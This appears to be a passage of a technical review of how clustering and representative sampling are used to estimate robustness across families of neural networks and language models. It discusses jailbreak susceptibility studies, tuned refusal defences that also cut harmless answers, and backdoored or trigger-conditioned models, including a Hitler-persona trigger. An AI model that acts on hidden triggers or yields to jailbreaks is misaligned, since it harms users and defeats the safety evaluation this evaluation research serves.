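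The average also covers ten thresholds, from 0.1 to 0.99. At 0.99, hardly any mutants share a cluster, so the method saves almost no time and makes almost no error. The 35.31% and 1.96% therefore don't describe any single threshold, and an evaluator who picks one that saves a lot of time should expect a larger error than the average.

Random selection saved more time than clustering, with a smaller average error. Lyons drew the same share of mutants from every layer, trying shares from 5% to 99%, and estimated the whole set's mutation score from them. A random sample can estimate this score without clustering because the score is an average over mutants. Unlike clustering, random selection doesn't give a separate result for each untested mutant, but there was no sign that clustering by weights helped estimate the score.

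DeepMAACC's distance measure may be part of the reason. Neurons 7 and 40 in the same layer are at least 33 apart by position alone, so the similarity of their mutants is at most 1/33, or 0.03. This is below every threshold that Lyons and Ghanbari tried, so the two mutants can share a cluster only if mutants of neurons numbered between 7 and 40 link them. But the numbering within a layer is arbitrary, and neuron 7 has no more in common with neuron 8 than with neuron 40.

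### Clustering mutants by their outputs

Ghanbari and Tavakkol (2025), in *Using Fourier Analysis and Mutant Clustering to Accelerate DNN Mutation Testing*, compared what mutants do instead of where they differ. Their tool, DM#, runs every mutant on a tiny sample of the test set, usually one image per class. For each class, this gives a list of probabilities, one for each image in the sample. A Fourier transform rewrites the list as a sum of waves of different frequencies, and DM# keeps only the size of each wave. For mutant μ, class *c* and a sample of *n* images, the size of the wave with frequency *j* is

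$$A_{\mu,c}(j)=\Big|\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\mu_c(x_k)\,e^{-2\pi i jk/n}\Big|$$

where μ<sub>c</sub>(*x<sub>k</sub>*) is the probability that the mutant gives to class *c* for image *x<sub>k</sub>*. The distance between mutants μ and ν, and the similarity that the clustering algorithm uses, are

$$\delta(\mu,\nu)=\max_c\sqrt{\sum_{j}\big(A_{\mu,c}(j)-A_{\nu,c}(j)\big)^2},\qquad \sigma(\mu,\nu)=e^{-\delta(\mu,\nu)}$$

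DM# takes the largest distance over all the classes because changing one neuron may affect only a few outputs, and averaging them with the many unchanged outputs would hide the difference.

Suppose the sample has four images, and one mutant gives them probabilities of 1, 0, 0 and 0 for the first class. All four waves then have size 1. If another mutant gives 0.6, 0, 0 and 0, its waves all have size 0.6. The distance between the two mutants for this class is √(4 × 0.4²) = 0.8. If no other class has a larger distance, the similarity is e<sup>−0.8</sup>, or 0.45.

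A third mutant that gives 0, 1, 0 and 0 also has four waves of size 1, so its distance from the first mutant is 0 for this class, although it recognises the wrong image. If all its outputs were shifted by one image in the same way, it would mislabel all four images, but its distance from a mutant that labels them all correctly would still be 0, because DM# ignores where the waves begin. A small change to a network is unlikely to cause exactly this shift.

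Keeping that information would add nothing new either, because the distance for each class would then equal the Euclidean distance between the two lists of probabilities, multiplied by √*n*. The size of the Fourier step's apparent benefit is therefore surprising. When Ghanbari and Tavakkol clustered the mutants directly by their outputs, the average score error rose from 0.72% to 17.5%. They credit the Fourier analysis, but the two versions may also scale distances differently, which affects which mutants merge. A comparison with Euclidean distance scaled by √*n* would help to settle this.

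Scale may also explain another of their findings. On the small networks they used to choose settings, taking more images per class made clusters harder to form, and eventually the similarity threshold made no difference. Ghanbari and Tavakkol think this happened because the larger sample revealed more differences between mutants. But the formula doesn't divide by the number of images, so distances tend to grow with the sample even when the typical difference per image stays the same.

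### Accuracy of the copied results

Ghanbari and Tavakkol chose the settings on four small networks and evaluated DM# on ten others, which had up to 7.9 million parameters. Eight of the ten classify images, and two are recurrent networks, which read text one word at a time. After clustering, the researchers tested a random member of each cluster and assigned its number of killed classes to the rest of the cluster.

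On average, DM# tested 35.71% fewer mutants and took 28.38% less time, with a score error of 0.72%. Forming the clusters accounts for the gap between the first two figures, and in one case it used up more than half of the potential saving. The table gives averages over five runs, except for the worst run and the last column, which comes from a single run:

| Network and data | Mutants not tested (%) | Time saved (%) | Score error (%) | Score error, worst run (%) | Error per mutant (%) |
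|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, letters | 37.2 | 35.6 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 3.8 |
| LeNet-5, photographed digits | 49.3 | 29.3 | 0.71 | 1.05 | 10.7 |
| ResNet-10, Caltech-101 | 26.7 | 20.0 | 0.81 | 1.39 | 6.0 |
| ResNet-10, CIFAR-10 | 42.5 | 38.3 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 1.3 |
| MobileNetV2, Caltech-101 | 28.1 | 12.1 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 4.8 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 36.4 | 22.9 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| EfficientNetB2, CIFAR-100 | 27.3 | 20.5 | 0.60 | 1.18 | 5.1 |
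| EfficientNetB2, dog breeds | 26.3 | 23.8 | 0.87 | 1.45 | 5.9 |
| Recurrent, film reviews | 47.3 | 47.1 | 1.93 | 3.53 | 17.5 |
| Recurrent, news articles | 36.0 | 34.3 | 1.65 | 3.00 | 3.3 |

Ghanbari and Tavakkol ignore the sign of the score error, so an overestimate in one run can't cancel an underestimate in another, as it could in the DeepMAACC trial. Errors on individual mutants within a run can still cancel. The last column compares each mutant's copied number of killed classes with its true number, so these errors can't cancel there. The average error per mutant across the ten networks is 5.8%, about eight times the average score error, so much of the score's accuracy comes from cancellation. Ghanbari and Tavakkol found that settings with a small score error also tended to have small errors per mutant, but the score error alone greatly understates how wrong an individual result may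 be.

Even the error per mutant probably understates the error in the copied results. The number of mutants in this check depends on the network's size, not on the share left untested, so it seems to include the representatives, whose results are exact. For the network that reads photographed digits, the average error was 0.54 classes per mutant. If only the untested half contributed to that error, the copied results were wrong on about one of the ten classes on average.

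The researchers also checked a simpler result, whether each mutant was killed at all. For eight of the ten networks, the test set killed every mutant, so copying "killed" from any mutant to any other was always correct, however poor the clusters. The perfect results on those eight networks are therefore no evidence that the clustering works.

The two text networks are more informative because some of their mutants survived. For film reviews, the test set killed 269 of 515 mutants. Copying results wrongly marked 44 of these as survivors and 19 of the true survivors as killed. If the check includes the representatives, all 63 errors fall among the roughly 240 untested mutants, so about a quarter of the copied results were wrong. Of the 271 mutants marked as survivors, 16% had actually been killed. But the average score error for this network was only 1.93%.

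Clustering worked much better for news articles, with six errors among 605 mutants. It misclassified three killed mutants as survivors and three survivors as killed, so its total of 143 killed was correct.

### DM# and random selection

Ghanbari and Tavakkol also tried testing a random 75% of the mutants. This cut the time by 36.27%, 1.28 times the saving from DM#, but the average score error was 8.5%, nearly 12 times that of DM#. Lyons found the reverse with clustering by weights, where random selection had the smaller error. One explanation is that outputs are a better basis for clusters than weights and positions.

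The size of the advantage is doubtful, however. Most of it comes from the two text networks, where random selection had errors of 32.42% and 27.67%. Without them, the average error is 3.2% for random selection and 0.46% for DM#, a ratio of about seven. Something other than the random draw probably affected the text networks' figures. Drawing 75% of the 515 film-review mutants at random should give an average error of about 2%, close to what DM# achieved. Random selection also cut the time on both text networks by about 69%, when leaving out a quarter of the mutants should save only about a quarter of the time.

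A few images can be enough to cluster the mutants but not to test them. When Ghanbari and Tavakkol tested all the mutants on a random sample as small as the one DM# uses, the score error averaged 82.57%. With one image per class, a mutant has only one chance to make a mistake in each class, so the test misses most of the classes that the full test set would kill. DM# uses the small sample only to group the mutants, then tests the representatives on the full set.

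### How small the clusters were

DM# still tested about 64% of the mutants, so the average cluster had only 1.6 members. Nearly two thirds of the results in each score were exact, which alone keeps the score error low. At the same rate, an evaluator with 200 traffic-sign networks would have to verify 129 of them, which would take about 90 days. Verifying all 200 would take 139 days, and verifying 10 representatives would take 7.

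Larger clusters sometimes worked. Ghanbari and Tavakkol took 4,180 measurements on the four small networks, varying the sample size and the similarity threshold to find settings that kept the score error to 5% or less and saved at least 10% of the time. Only 124 measurements (3%) met both conditions, but half of those left out 73% or more of the mutants, and one left out 93%. The researchers set DM# to leave out 26% to 56% of the mutants because higher reductions met the conditions on fewer of the networks. They could identify these settings only because they had tested every mutant, and they caution that the same range may not suit other networks.

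*Provably Lossless Acceleration of DNN Mutation Testing via Memoization* (2026) proposes saving time on mutants by storing the results of calculations and reusing them, with no loss of accuracy. If a mutant differs from the original network in a single neuron, every layer before that neuron produces the same activations in both, so a tester can compute them once and reuse them for many mutants. This wouldn't help with networks trained from different seeds, because their weights usually differ from the first layer onwards.

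## Trials on populations of language models

The model families most developers face have little in common with mutants of one small classifier. The closest published trial on such families is the jailbreak study by Helm and colleagues. Its first population has 82 models, ranging from Llama 3.2 1B, one of Meta's smallest, to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its second population is Google's Gemma 3 4B run with each of 100 system prompts.

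One of the study's two main experiments predicts how often attacks on a model succeed, partly from the model's position among other models. The other tunes defences on a few models and applies them to the rest. Neither experiment uses a medoid's attack success rate as the estimate for the rest of its cluster, so the study tests the idea of representatives only indirectly.

### A distance between written answers

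Helm and colleagues send every model the same probe inputs and turn each answer into an embedding. If a model answers a probe more than once, they average its embeddings for that probe. For models *i* and *i′* and *m* probes, the distance is

$$D_{ii'}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\|\mu_{ij}-\mu_{i'j}\|^2}$$

where μ<sub>ij</sub> is model *i*'s average embedding for probe *j*. Suppose there are two probes and an embedding has only two numbers. Model A's embeddings are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and model B's are (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). The models differ only on the first probe, where the squared difference is 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.4. Their distance is √(0.4/2) = 0.45.

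In the trial, each model answered each prompt only once, at a setting that makes answers vary between attempts, so even two copies of the same model would have a distance above zero. On average, this randomness adds the variance of both models' answers to the squared distance, which makes a model whose answers vary more look farther from all the others than it is.

The researchers then use classical multidimensional scaling to place the models on a map with a few dimensions, usually eight. If *D*<sup>(2)</sup> is the table of squared distances and *H* is the same kind of centring matrix as in CKA, the method computes

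$$B=-\tfrac{1}{2}\,H D^{(2)} H$$

Each entry of *B* is large if two models lie in the same direction from the centre of the population and negative if they lie in opposite directions. The strongest patterns in *B*, its leading eigenvectors, give the coordinates. Distances on the map roughly match the measured ones, and a prediction method can use eight numbers per model instead of a long list of embeddings.

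An embedding reflects an answer's subject, wording and style as well as whether the model refused, so two models that refuse exactly the same requests in different words can lie some distance apart on the map. To check that the map still helps predict susceptibility, the researchers built one from each category of prompt and used it to predict attack success in the other categories. They predicted each model's attack success by averaging that of its five nearest neighbours. Maps from every category gave better predictions than the population average.

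Even the map built from harmless prompts did about as well as one from a typical harmful category, so an evaluator might be able to compare models without sending them harmful requests. But these harmless prompts resemble the harmful ones in form or style, so they may show which models refuse too readily. Ordinary questions about cooking or arithmetic might work less well.

### Predicting how often attacks succeed

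The prompts come from a collection of attacks that lead up to a harmful request over several messages. Helm and colleagues sent only the last message of each attack, and sent the same messages to every model. An attacker who used the whole conversation, or adapted the wording to one model, might succeed more often.

Two judges scored the answers. A keyword judge counts an attack as successful if the answer has at least ten characters and contains none of 30 refusal phrases. The other judge, the language model GPT-4o mini, decides whether the answer gives substantive help. On a sample of 493 prompts, the average attack success rate was 51.3% with the keyword judge and 22.6% with GPT-4o mini. The two judges ranked the models similarly, with a correlation of 0.87, but one judge's rates aren't comparable with the other's. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below use the keyword judge.

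For the prediction experiment, the researchers used the 79 models with nearly complete answers. They split them at random into 50 reference models, whose full attack success rates were available to the prediction method, and 29 test models. They did this 200 times. Each test model answered *m* probes drawn at random from the 2,622, and the method combined two estimates of its attack success rate:

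$$\hat y=\alpha\,\bar y_m+(1-\alpha)\,h(\psi)$$

Here $\bar y_m$ is the success rate of the *m* attacks on the model itself, and *h*(ψ) is a prediction from the model's position ψ on the map. The method learns the weight α from the reference models.

The task was to identify the most susceptible quarter of the models. Precision is the share of flagged models that belong to that quarter, and recall is the share of that quarter that the evaluator flags. The area under the precision–recall curve summarises both across all cut-offs for flagging. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.25. With 50 probes, 98% fewer than the full test, the combined estimate scored 0.94 and position alone scored 0.87. With ten probes, the combined estimate scored 0.84.

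A score of 0.94 doesn't mean that the method finds every susceptible model. About seven of the 29 test models belong to the top quarter. Suppose a ranking puts six of them first and the seventh in 12th place. By the usual calculation, it scores

(6 × 1 + 7/12) / 7 = 0.94.

An evaluator who then ran the full test on the first seven models would miss the last susceptible one.

With 50 probes, most of the accuracy also comes from testing the model itself. Its own sampled score had an average weight of 84%, compared with 17% with one probe. Adding the position to the sampled score reduced the average error by 5.2 points with five probes but by only 0.3 points with 50. Position helps most when there are too few probes to measure the model directly. For a model with a true rate of 50%, the sampling error has a standard deviation of 22 points with five probes and 7 points with 50.

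A simpler alternative was the Rasch model, which exam boards use to estimate a candidate's ability from the difficulty of the questions answered correctly. It did better than position alone with ten or more probes. With five probes, combining it with position and the sampled score gave an average error of 10.8 points, compared with 12.5 for the Rasch model alone.

The 98% saving applies only to each new model. The 50 reference models each answered all 2,622 prompts, giving 131,100 answers, and the 29 test models added 1,450. Testing all 79 models in full would take about 207,000 answers, so the method saves 36% on this population. The saving grows as the evaluator adds models and reuses the reference results. Unlike a scheme that tests only representatives, this method tests every model on at least a small set of prompts.

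### When nearby models have similar scores

The theory behind the predictions relies on an assumption much like the one needed for copying scores within a cluster. Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026), in *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, prove that the score of a model's nearest neighbour eventually gives a better prediction than the model's own score on a few questions. The proof assumes that, for any two models *f* and *f′* with positions ψ and ψ′,

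$$|y(f)-y(f')|\;\le\;\gamma\,\|\psi-\psi'\|$$

The constant γ plays the same role as *L* did for robust accuracy. Adding reference models tends to bring the nearest one closer, which tightens the limit on the error. But the theorem assumes the inequality holds. It also requires reference models near any model an evaluator might want to predict, and an unusual model may have none nearby.

Tests of the approach used ordinary benchmark scores for up to 95 models. Each test held out all the models from one line, such as every version of Llama, and predicted their scores from the rest. With four questions from a medical exam, predictions from a model's position had an average error of 9.7 points, compared with 17.7 for predictions from the model's own answers. But with 64 mathematics questions, predictions from position had the larger error, 7.0 points compared with 3.9.

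The random splits in the jailbreak study were less demanding, since closely related models, such as the three versions of GPT-4o, could fall on both sides of a split. An evaluator with many versions of one model will usually have closely related models too, but someone testing the first model from a new developer won't.

Helm, Johnson and Priebe also acknowledge that nearest-neighbour predictions can't go beyond the range of the reference models' scores. Their main concern is new models that outperform every reference model. In a robustness test, the more serious case is a new model that is less robust than every reference model. If the most susceptible reference model has an attack success rate of 80%, a nearest-neighbour prediction for a model at 95% will be at least 15 points too low.

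All these comparisons require every model to answer the same probes, which past test records often don't provide. Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, describe a public collection of results for 165 models in which 59% of pairs have no benchmark in common. They propose comparing answers to similar questions as well as identical ones:

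$$A_{ii'}=\frac{\sum_{j}\sum_{l}k_Q(q_j,q_l)\,k_R(x_{ij},x_{i'l})}{\sum_{j}\sum_{l}k_Q(q_j,q_l)}$$

*k<sub>Q</sub>* measures the similarity of two questions, *k<sub>R</sub>* measures the similarity of two answers, and *x<sub>ij</sub>* is the embedding of model *i*'s answer to question *q<sub>j</sub>*. The sums run over the questions that each model has answered. The score *A* is therefore an average similarity between answers that gives more weight to pairs of similar questions. The squared distance between models *i* and *i′* is *A<sub>ii</sub>* + *A<sub>i′i′</sub>* − 2*A<sub>ii′</sub>*.

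On 16 tasks from the public collection, with one question per task, this distance lowered the average prediction error from 11.6 to 7.0 points. An evaluator could use it to compare new models with old ones without repeating the old tests. But these results are again for benchmark scores, and a model may be more likely to refuse one question than another on the same subject.

### Defences tuned on three medoids

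The jailbreak study's other main experiment tests a defence that places a single example of a harmful request and a refusal before the user's message. Helm and colleagues collected 220 such examples from models on which attacks seldom succeeded. They chose 23 development models, 13 medoids and ten picked at random. For each model, they tried all 220 examples against 99 attacks and kept the one with the lowest attack success rate.

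They then tried each development model's defence on 30 randomly chosen models, using 550 attacks. Fifteen of the models outside the development set received all 23 defences. For each of these 15 targets, the researchers took the defence from the nearest development model and recorded how far the attack success rate fell. They repeated this with only three development models to choose from, all of them medoids:

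| Defence given to each target | Average fall, keyword judge (points) | Average fall, language-model judge (points) |
|---|---|---|
| From the nearest of 23 development models | 27.6 | 15.0 |
| From the nearest of three medoids | 25.8 | 14.9 |
| The best single defence, the same for every target | 28.2 | 15.0 |

The three medoids recovered 93% of the average benefit when scored by the keyword judge and 99% when scored by the language-model judge. Tuning a defence on one model takes 220 × 99 = 21,780 answers, so a developer needs about 65,000 answers for three models, compared with about 501,000 for 23.

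The experiment measured how much a defence helped, not how often attacks succeeded without it, so it doesn't show that testing three models would reveal how susceptible the others are. If a defence cuts the attack success rate from 80% to 55% in one model and from 30% to 5% in another, both improve by 25 points, but the first is still far more susceptible. The researchers also chose the medoids from distances based on all 2,622 prompts, so every model had already answered the full set of attacks, which an evaluator would be trying to avoid.

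An evaluator who saw only the 93% average also couldn't tell a small loss on every model from a total loss on one. If 14 of the 15 targets got the full benefit and the last got none, the average would be 14/15, or 93% of the full benefit. The 99% from the other judge makes a total loss less likely here.

The last row of the table suggests that so few medoids were enough partly because one defence worked on nearly every target. Giving that defence to every target did at least as well as choosing among 23, and it was the best available choice for about 40% of the targets. A developer couldn't have known in advance which defence this would be, but its broad success made choosing the right neighbour less important. Using medoids still helped, since sets of two to five medoids did better than random sets of the same size.

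A comparison on 30 targets that had a development model from the same provider gives more direct evidence for using distance. A defence from the nearest development model lowered attack success by 32.7 points on average, while a defence from a same-provider model lowered it by 28.6. With the language-model judge, the reductions were much closer, at 22.1 and 21.2 points.

Defences also worked less well on more distant models, with a correlation of −0.88 between distance and benefit. This figure comes from the averages of ten distance bands, which hide much of the variation between individual pairs. On a two-dimensional map, the correlation was −0.44, which could be due to chance.

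The defences also made the models answer fewer harmless requests. The development models answered 73% of 100 harmless prompts without a defence but only 41% with the defence tuned on those models. When measured by the language-model judge, the share fell from 68% to 47%. On attacks that the researchers hadn't used for tuning, harmful answers fell by about as much as answers to harmless prompts. Much of the apparent protection may therefore come from making the models refuse more requests of every kind. Such a general effect might transfer between models more easily than a defence that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests.

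### Three uneven clusters

Helm and colleagues also applied agglomerative clustering with average linkage to all 82 models. Three clusters, with 67, 12 and 3 members, gave the highest silhouette score. They see this as independent evidence that the population has about three kinds of behaviour, which would explain why three medoids were enough for the defences.

The evidence is weak, since the silhouette score was 0.250 for three clusters, 0.242 for four or five, and 0.231 for two. A score of 0.25 means that a model's average distance to others in its own cluster is about a quarter less than its average distance to models in the nearest other cluster. The scores are also so close that an evaluator would have little reason to prefer three clusters to five.

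The cluster of three contains Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Inflection 3 Productivity and GLM-5, which are all unusually resistant, so outliers are not always the weakest models. No attack on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded, and only 2.6% of those on GLM-5 did. Most of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's refusals were brief blocks by a content filter, and its attack success rate might be much higher without that filter.

The cluster of 12 contains many models that reason at length before answering, including OpenAI's o1 and o4-mini, along with some small and medium-sized open models. These models may have clustered together as much because of their style of answering as because of any shared weakness.

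The main cluster of 67 models is too broad for one model's attack success rate to represent it. Of the 79 models with usable results, about 20 are in the most susceptible quarter and another 20 in the least susceptible. Only 15 models lie outside the main cluster, so it must contain at least five from each of these quarters. Copying the medoid's rate to the whole cluster would give these most and least susceptible models the same score.

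More clusters might solve this problem, but the study doesn't establish how many an evaluator would need. As with Jung and colleagues' designs, existing data would be enough to find out. The researchers could compare copied scores with measured ones for two clusters, three and so on.

### One model under 100 system prompts

Helm and colleagues built the second population from one model, Gemma 3 4B, by varying its system prompt. They chose this model because its attack success rate was closest to the median of the first population. Another language model wrote the 100 system prompts. Some set safety rules, while others specified a tone, persona, output format or specialist subject. Across these prompts, the attack success rate ranged from 22.1% to 79.6%.

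This range matters to developers because they often change a system prompt without treating the result as a new model. An evaluator who tested the most resistant version and assumed the same result for the most susceptible would be wrong by 57.5 points. The weight distance between the two versions is zero, so it could not be used to detect the error.

Comparing answers worked better, though less well than in the first population. With 50 probes, the combined estimate identified the most susceptible quarter with an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.86, compared with 0.94 for the 79 models in the earlier prediction experiment. With ten probes, the area was 0.73, compared with 0.84. The versions probably had more similar attack success rates than the different models, which would make the top quarter harder to separate from the rest.

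Defences tuned on other versions transferred well, doing better than randomly chosen examples for 91% of the 55 targets. Taking the defence from the nearest version rather than a random one increased the benefit by only one point. Ten of the 21 development versions had the same tuned defence, so the choice of neighbour often made no difference.

### Abstaining when a cluster is too small

*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a system developed at Google DeepMind, estimates a language model's error rate on a benchmark from a small number of questions. It learns from other models' results which questions models tend to get wrong together, so each answer from the new model helps predict its results on questions it hasn't been asked. Using other models' results can make the estimate worse if those models are unlike the one being tested. To try to prevent this, ProEval uses only results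 from models in the same cluster.

To form the clusters, the researchers list which questions each model got wrong on other benchmarks and compress each list to about 12 numbers. They then fit a Gaussian mixture, which treats each cluster as a cloud of points with its own centre and shape. The system uses only the other models in the target's cluster as evidence, and abstains if there are fewer than three.

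The researchers ran 78 experiments on six benchmarks, with 13 to 15 models on each and 20 questions per estimate:

| Models used as evidence | Estimates made | Average error (points) | Median error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same cluster | 78 | 3.94 | 1.25 |
| Same cluster, abstaining if fewer than three | 61 | 2.74 | 1.09 |
| All other models | 78 | 2.77 | 1.31 |
| All other models, abstaining if none is similar enough | 36 | 1.70 | 1.20 |

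Abstaining in 17 cases lowered the cluster method's average error by 30%. Judging from the two averages, the error in those 17 cases must have averaged about 8.2 points, three times the error in the rest. A small cluster was therefore a useful warning that the estimate might be poor, but the evaluator still has to test those 17 cases in some other way.

The benefit of clustering itself is less clear. Without abstention, it gave a higher average error than using all the other models, although its median error was slightly lower. With abstention, the averages were almost equal, even though the cluster method skipped its hardest cases. In the last row, the system abstained unless at least one other model's results had a rank correlation of 0.7 or more with the target's. This gave the lowest average error but left more than half the cases without an estimate.

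Using names to choose which models' results to rely on would also have been risky. In a separate trial on mathematics questions, Huang and colleagues found that estimates using Gemma 3 12B were off by more than 10 points, while using Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash to estimate each other's results gave errors below one point. All three models come from Google, and the two Gemma models differ mainly in size.

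These experiments measured wrong answers and disagreement with human safety ratings, not resistance to attack. The abstention rule could also miss the largest problem in the jailbreak study, a cluster of 67 models that includes both highly resistant and highly susceptible ones. The rule would accept that cluster but abstain for each of the three resistant models, each of which has only two neighbours in its cluster.

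## The vulnerable network that the subset leaves out

An evaluator who tests only representatives may approve a family that contains a badly vulnerable network. Clustering can miss a critical network, meaning one whose robustness result would change the evaluator's decision, because its answers to the probes may be close to those of other networks. An outlier, whose answers are far from all the others', may also have a robustness result that wouldn't change the decision.

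Suppose a company refuses to use any classifier with a robust accuracy below 40%, and any language model on which attacks succeed too often. A member is then critical if it breaks the rule, because its result would keep it out of use. The table gives an example of each combination:

| | Critical | Not critical |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual on the probes | N18 in the family of eight, with a robust accuracy of 20% | The three jailbreak-resistant models in Helm and colleagues' smallest cluster |
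| Ordinary on the probes | The weakest of Le and Cao's ten MNIST networks | The 50 copies of ResNet-50 that D'Amour and colleagues tested on images with changed brightness |

The weakest of Le and Cao's networks was 83 points below the best, so it had proofs for at most 17% of its images.

Whether a network is critical depends on the decision. A company looking for the most resistant language model would need to test the three resistant outliers, since one of them could be the best choice. A modest difference can also be critical when scores are near a limit. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes a small Llama model whose harmfulness score after fine-tuning could be 0.73 or 0.82, depending only on the random seed. With a limit of 0.80, the seed would determine whether the model passed, but with a limit of 0.50, both versions would fail, so either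 could represent the other.

Clustering can expose a vulnerable network that looks unusual, because such a network may end up alone or in a very small cluster, where the evaluator tests it or one much like it. But clustering has no way to identify a vulnerable network that looks ordinary. If a vulnerable network and a robust one answer every probe identically, they have the same distance to every other member, so the algorithm has no basis for choosing the vulnerable one.

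### How a vulnerable network can look ordinary

Some networks trained to resist attacks have almost no resistance. In standard adversarial training, the developer runs a multi-step attack on every batch of training images, which takes roughly ten times as much computing as ordinary training. A faster version uses a single-step attack, but it sometimes causes catastrophic overfitting, in which the network suddenly loses its resistance to stronger attacks while still resisting the single-step one.

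*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a network whose accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5% during one pass through the training data. In a batch-by-batch record of such a collapse, accuracy on undisturbed images rose while accuracy under attack fell from 44% to 11%. An evaluator who tested only on undisturbed images would therefore see little sign of the change.

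This can happen to some members of a family and not to others. In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, Li, Jana and colleagues (2020) compared two runs of the same fast recipe on CIFAR-10. Both networks collapsed near the end of training, but one recovered within a few batches and the other never did. They also tried 25 seeds on a longer schedule of 100 passes through the data, and every run collapsed before the 70th pass. A developer who makes 200 networks with the shorter recipe may therefore get mostly robust ones and a few that barely resist strong attacks.

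Using a quick single-step attack to pick the weakest-looking member of each cluster can make the subset more likely to miss a vulnerable network. As *SORA* (2026) explains, resistance to the single-step attack rises rapidly during the collapse, so a collapsed network could rank among the strongest. A short multi-step attack would reveal the weakness.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines fine-tuned language models that behave badly only when something in the prompt triggers it. This resembles a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants, except that the model learns it from its training data without anyone intending it to. The paper also uses a deliberate backdoor from an earlier experiment, in which researchers trained a model on harmless data plus a few specially formatted examples written in the persona of Hitler. The model behaved normally in most contexts but adopted the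 persona when the formatting appeared. Probes without that formatting would probably place the model close to harmless versions of itself.

Other failures have no obvious trigger and are just rare. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (*PosteriorBench*, 2026) studied behaviours that a small language model shows at rates from one answer in ten to one in 100,000. They collected 50 million answers to each of 20 prompts so that even the rarest behaviours would turn up about 500 times. An evaluator comparing a family of networks would collect far fewer. Suppose one version gives a harmful answer once in 100,000 answers and another never does. An evaluator who collects 1,000 answers from each has a 99% chance of seeing no harmful answer from either. In a million answers after release, the first version would give about ten harmful ones.

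The weakness can also be deliberate. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a network can give it a weakness that no feasible number of queries will reveal.

### The chance of missing it

If the evaluator has no information about which members are critical, the chance of missing them depends only on how many there are and how many networks the evaluator tests. For a family of *N* networks with *c* critical members and *k* representatives, the chance of testing none of the critical ones is

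$$P(\text{miss all})=\binom{N-c}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

With one critical network among 200 and ten representatives, this is 190/200, or 95%. With five critical networks, all five have to fall among the 190 that the evaluator doesn't test:

$$\frac{190}{200}\times\frac{189}{199}\times\frac{188}{198}\times\frac{187}{197}\times\frac{186}{196}\approx 77\%$$

Testing 50 networks instead of 10 would lower these chances to 75% and 23%, but verification would take about 35 days instead of 7.

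Clustering doesn't improve the odds for a critical network that looks ordinary. Suppose the evaluator tests one random member of each cluster, and the critical network is equally likely to be any member of the family. The chance that it belongs to a cluster of size *s* is *s*/*N*, and the chance that the evaluator then draws it is 1/*s*. The two sizes cancel, so each cluster contributes 1/*N*, and the total over all *k* clusters is

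$$P(\text{find})=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{s_j}{N}\times\frac{1}{s_j}=\frac{k}{N}$$

For ten clusters and 200 networks, this is 5% whatever the sizes of the clusters, the same as for ten networks drawn at random from the whole family.

Clustering can even do worse than a random draw, because a network that looks ordinary probably belongs to a large cluster. Suppose the 200 networks form one cluster of 110 and nine clusters of ten, and the evaluator draws one network from each cluster. If the critical network is in the large cluster, the evaluator has a 1 in 110 chance (0.9%) of drawing it. If all five critical networks are there, the chance of drawing one rises to 4.5%, whereas testing ten networks drawn at random from the whole family would find at least one 23% of the time.

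Repeating medoid selection on the same distances will usually produce the same ten networks, so a critical network left out once will usually be left out again. Random draws at least give every member of the family some chance of being tested in the next round.

Ten good results are therefore weak evidence against rare weaknesses. A random sample of ten would miss all the critical networks about 5% of the time even if the family had 50 of them. By the usual 95% standard, the evaluator could conclude only that at most about a quarter of the family is critical.

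### How the selection hides outliers

The usual ways of choosing representatives often leave out a critical network even when it looks unusual, which should make it easier to find. A medoid is the most central member of its cluster, so an outlier is usually tested only if it has its own cluster. K-medoids gives it one only if doing so lowers the total distance more than placing that medoid elsewhere would.

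Suppose an outlier disagrees with its medoid on 20 probes and has no close neighbours. Making it a medoid lowers the total distance by 20. In a group of 60 similar networks, a second medoid that brings 30 of them one probe closer lowers the total by 30. The algorithm therefore places the extra medoid in the group, and the outlier stays in a cluster whose medoid represents it poorly. The larger the group, the farther away an outlier has to be to be tested itself.

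A small number of clusters can make this unavoidable. Suppose a family consists of one large group of similar networks and 12 networks that resemble no others, and the evaluator picks ten representatives. Even if only one comes from the large group, at least three of the 12 go untested, whichever algorithm the evaluator uses. The evaluator then assigns each of those three the result of a network that behaves quite differently.

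The distance measure can also fail to reveal a network that is unusual in only one respect. For example, suppose 20 of 1,000 probe photographs show signs at night, and one network misreads all 20 while the rest of the family reads them correctly. If two typical members disagree on 5% of the probes, the faulty network will disagree with the others on about 7%. In a family where most distances range from 4% to 8%, it won't look like an outlier.

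Checking the results against the family's average wouldn't reveal the problem. Robust accuracy runs from 0% to 100%, so one network among 200 can shift the mean by at most 0.5 percentage points. If the members' scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, the average of ten randomly chosen networks will typically be about 1.5 points from the true mean, which is larger than that shift.

Medians can hide a larger share of weak networks. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) reports on networks that judge whether two objects are the same. Researchers fine-tuned five copies of each network, changing only how they batched the training examples. Two copies of one network and one copy of another did much worse than the rest on all three sets of images unlike the training data. The main results give the median of the five scores, which in both cases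 is the score of a good copy, and only the appendix shows the weak ones. One or two bad copies in five is far more than one in 200, so bad members aren't always rare.

### When a miss matters

Missing a vulnerable network matters most when every member of the family may be used. Suppose a carmaker installs the 200 traffic-sign networks in a million cars, with 5,000 cars for each version. If one version is critical and the subset leaves it out, 5,000 cars have a network that should have failed the test, and the family's high average robustness doesn't protect the people in them.

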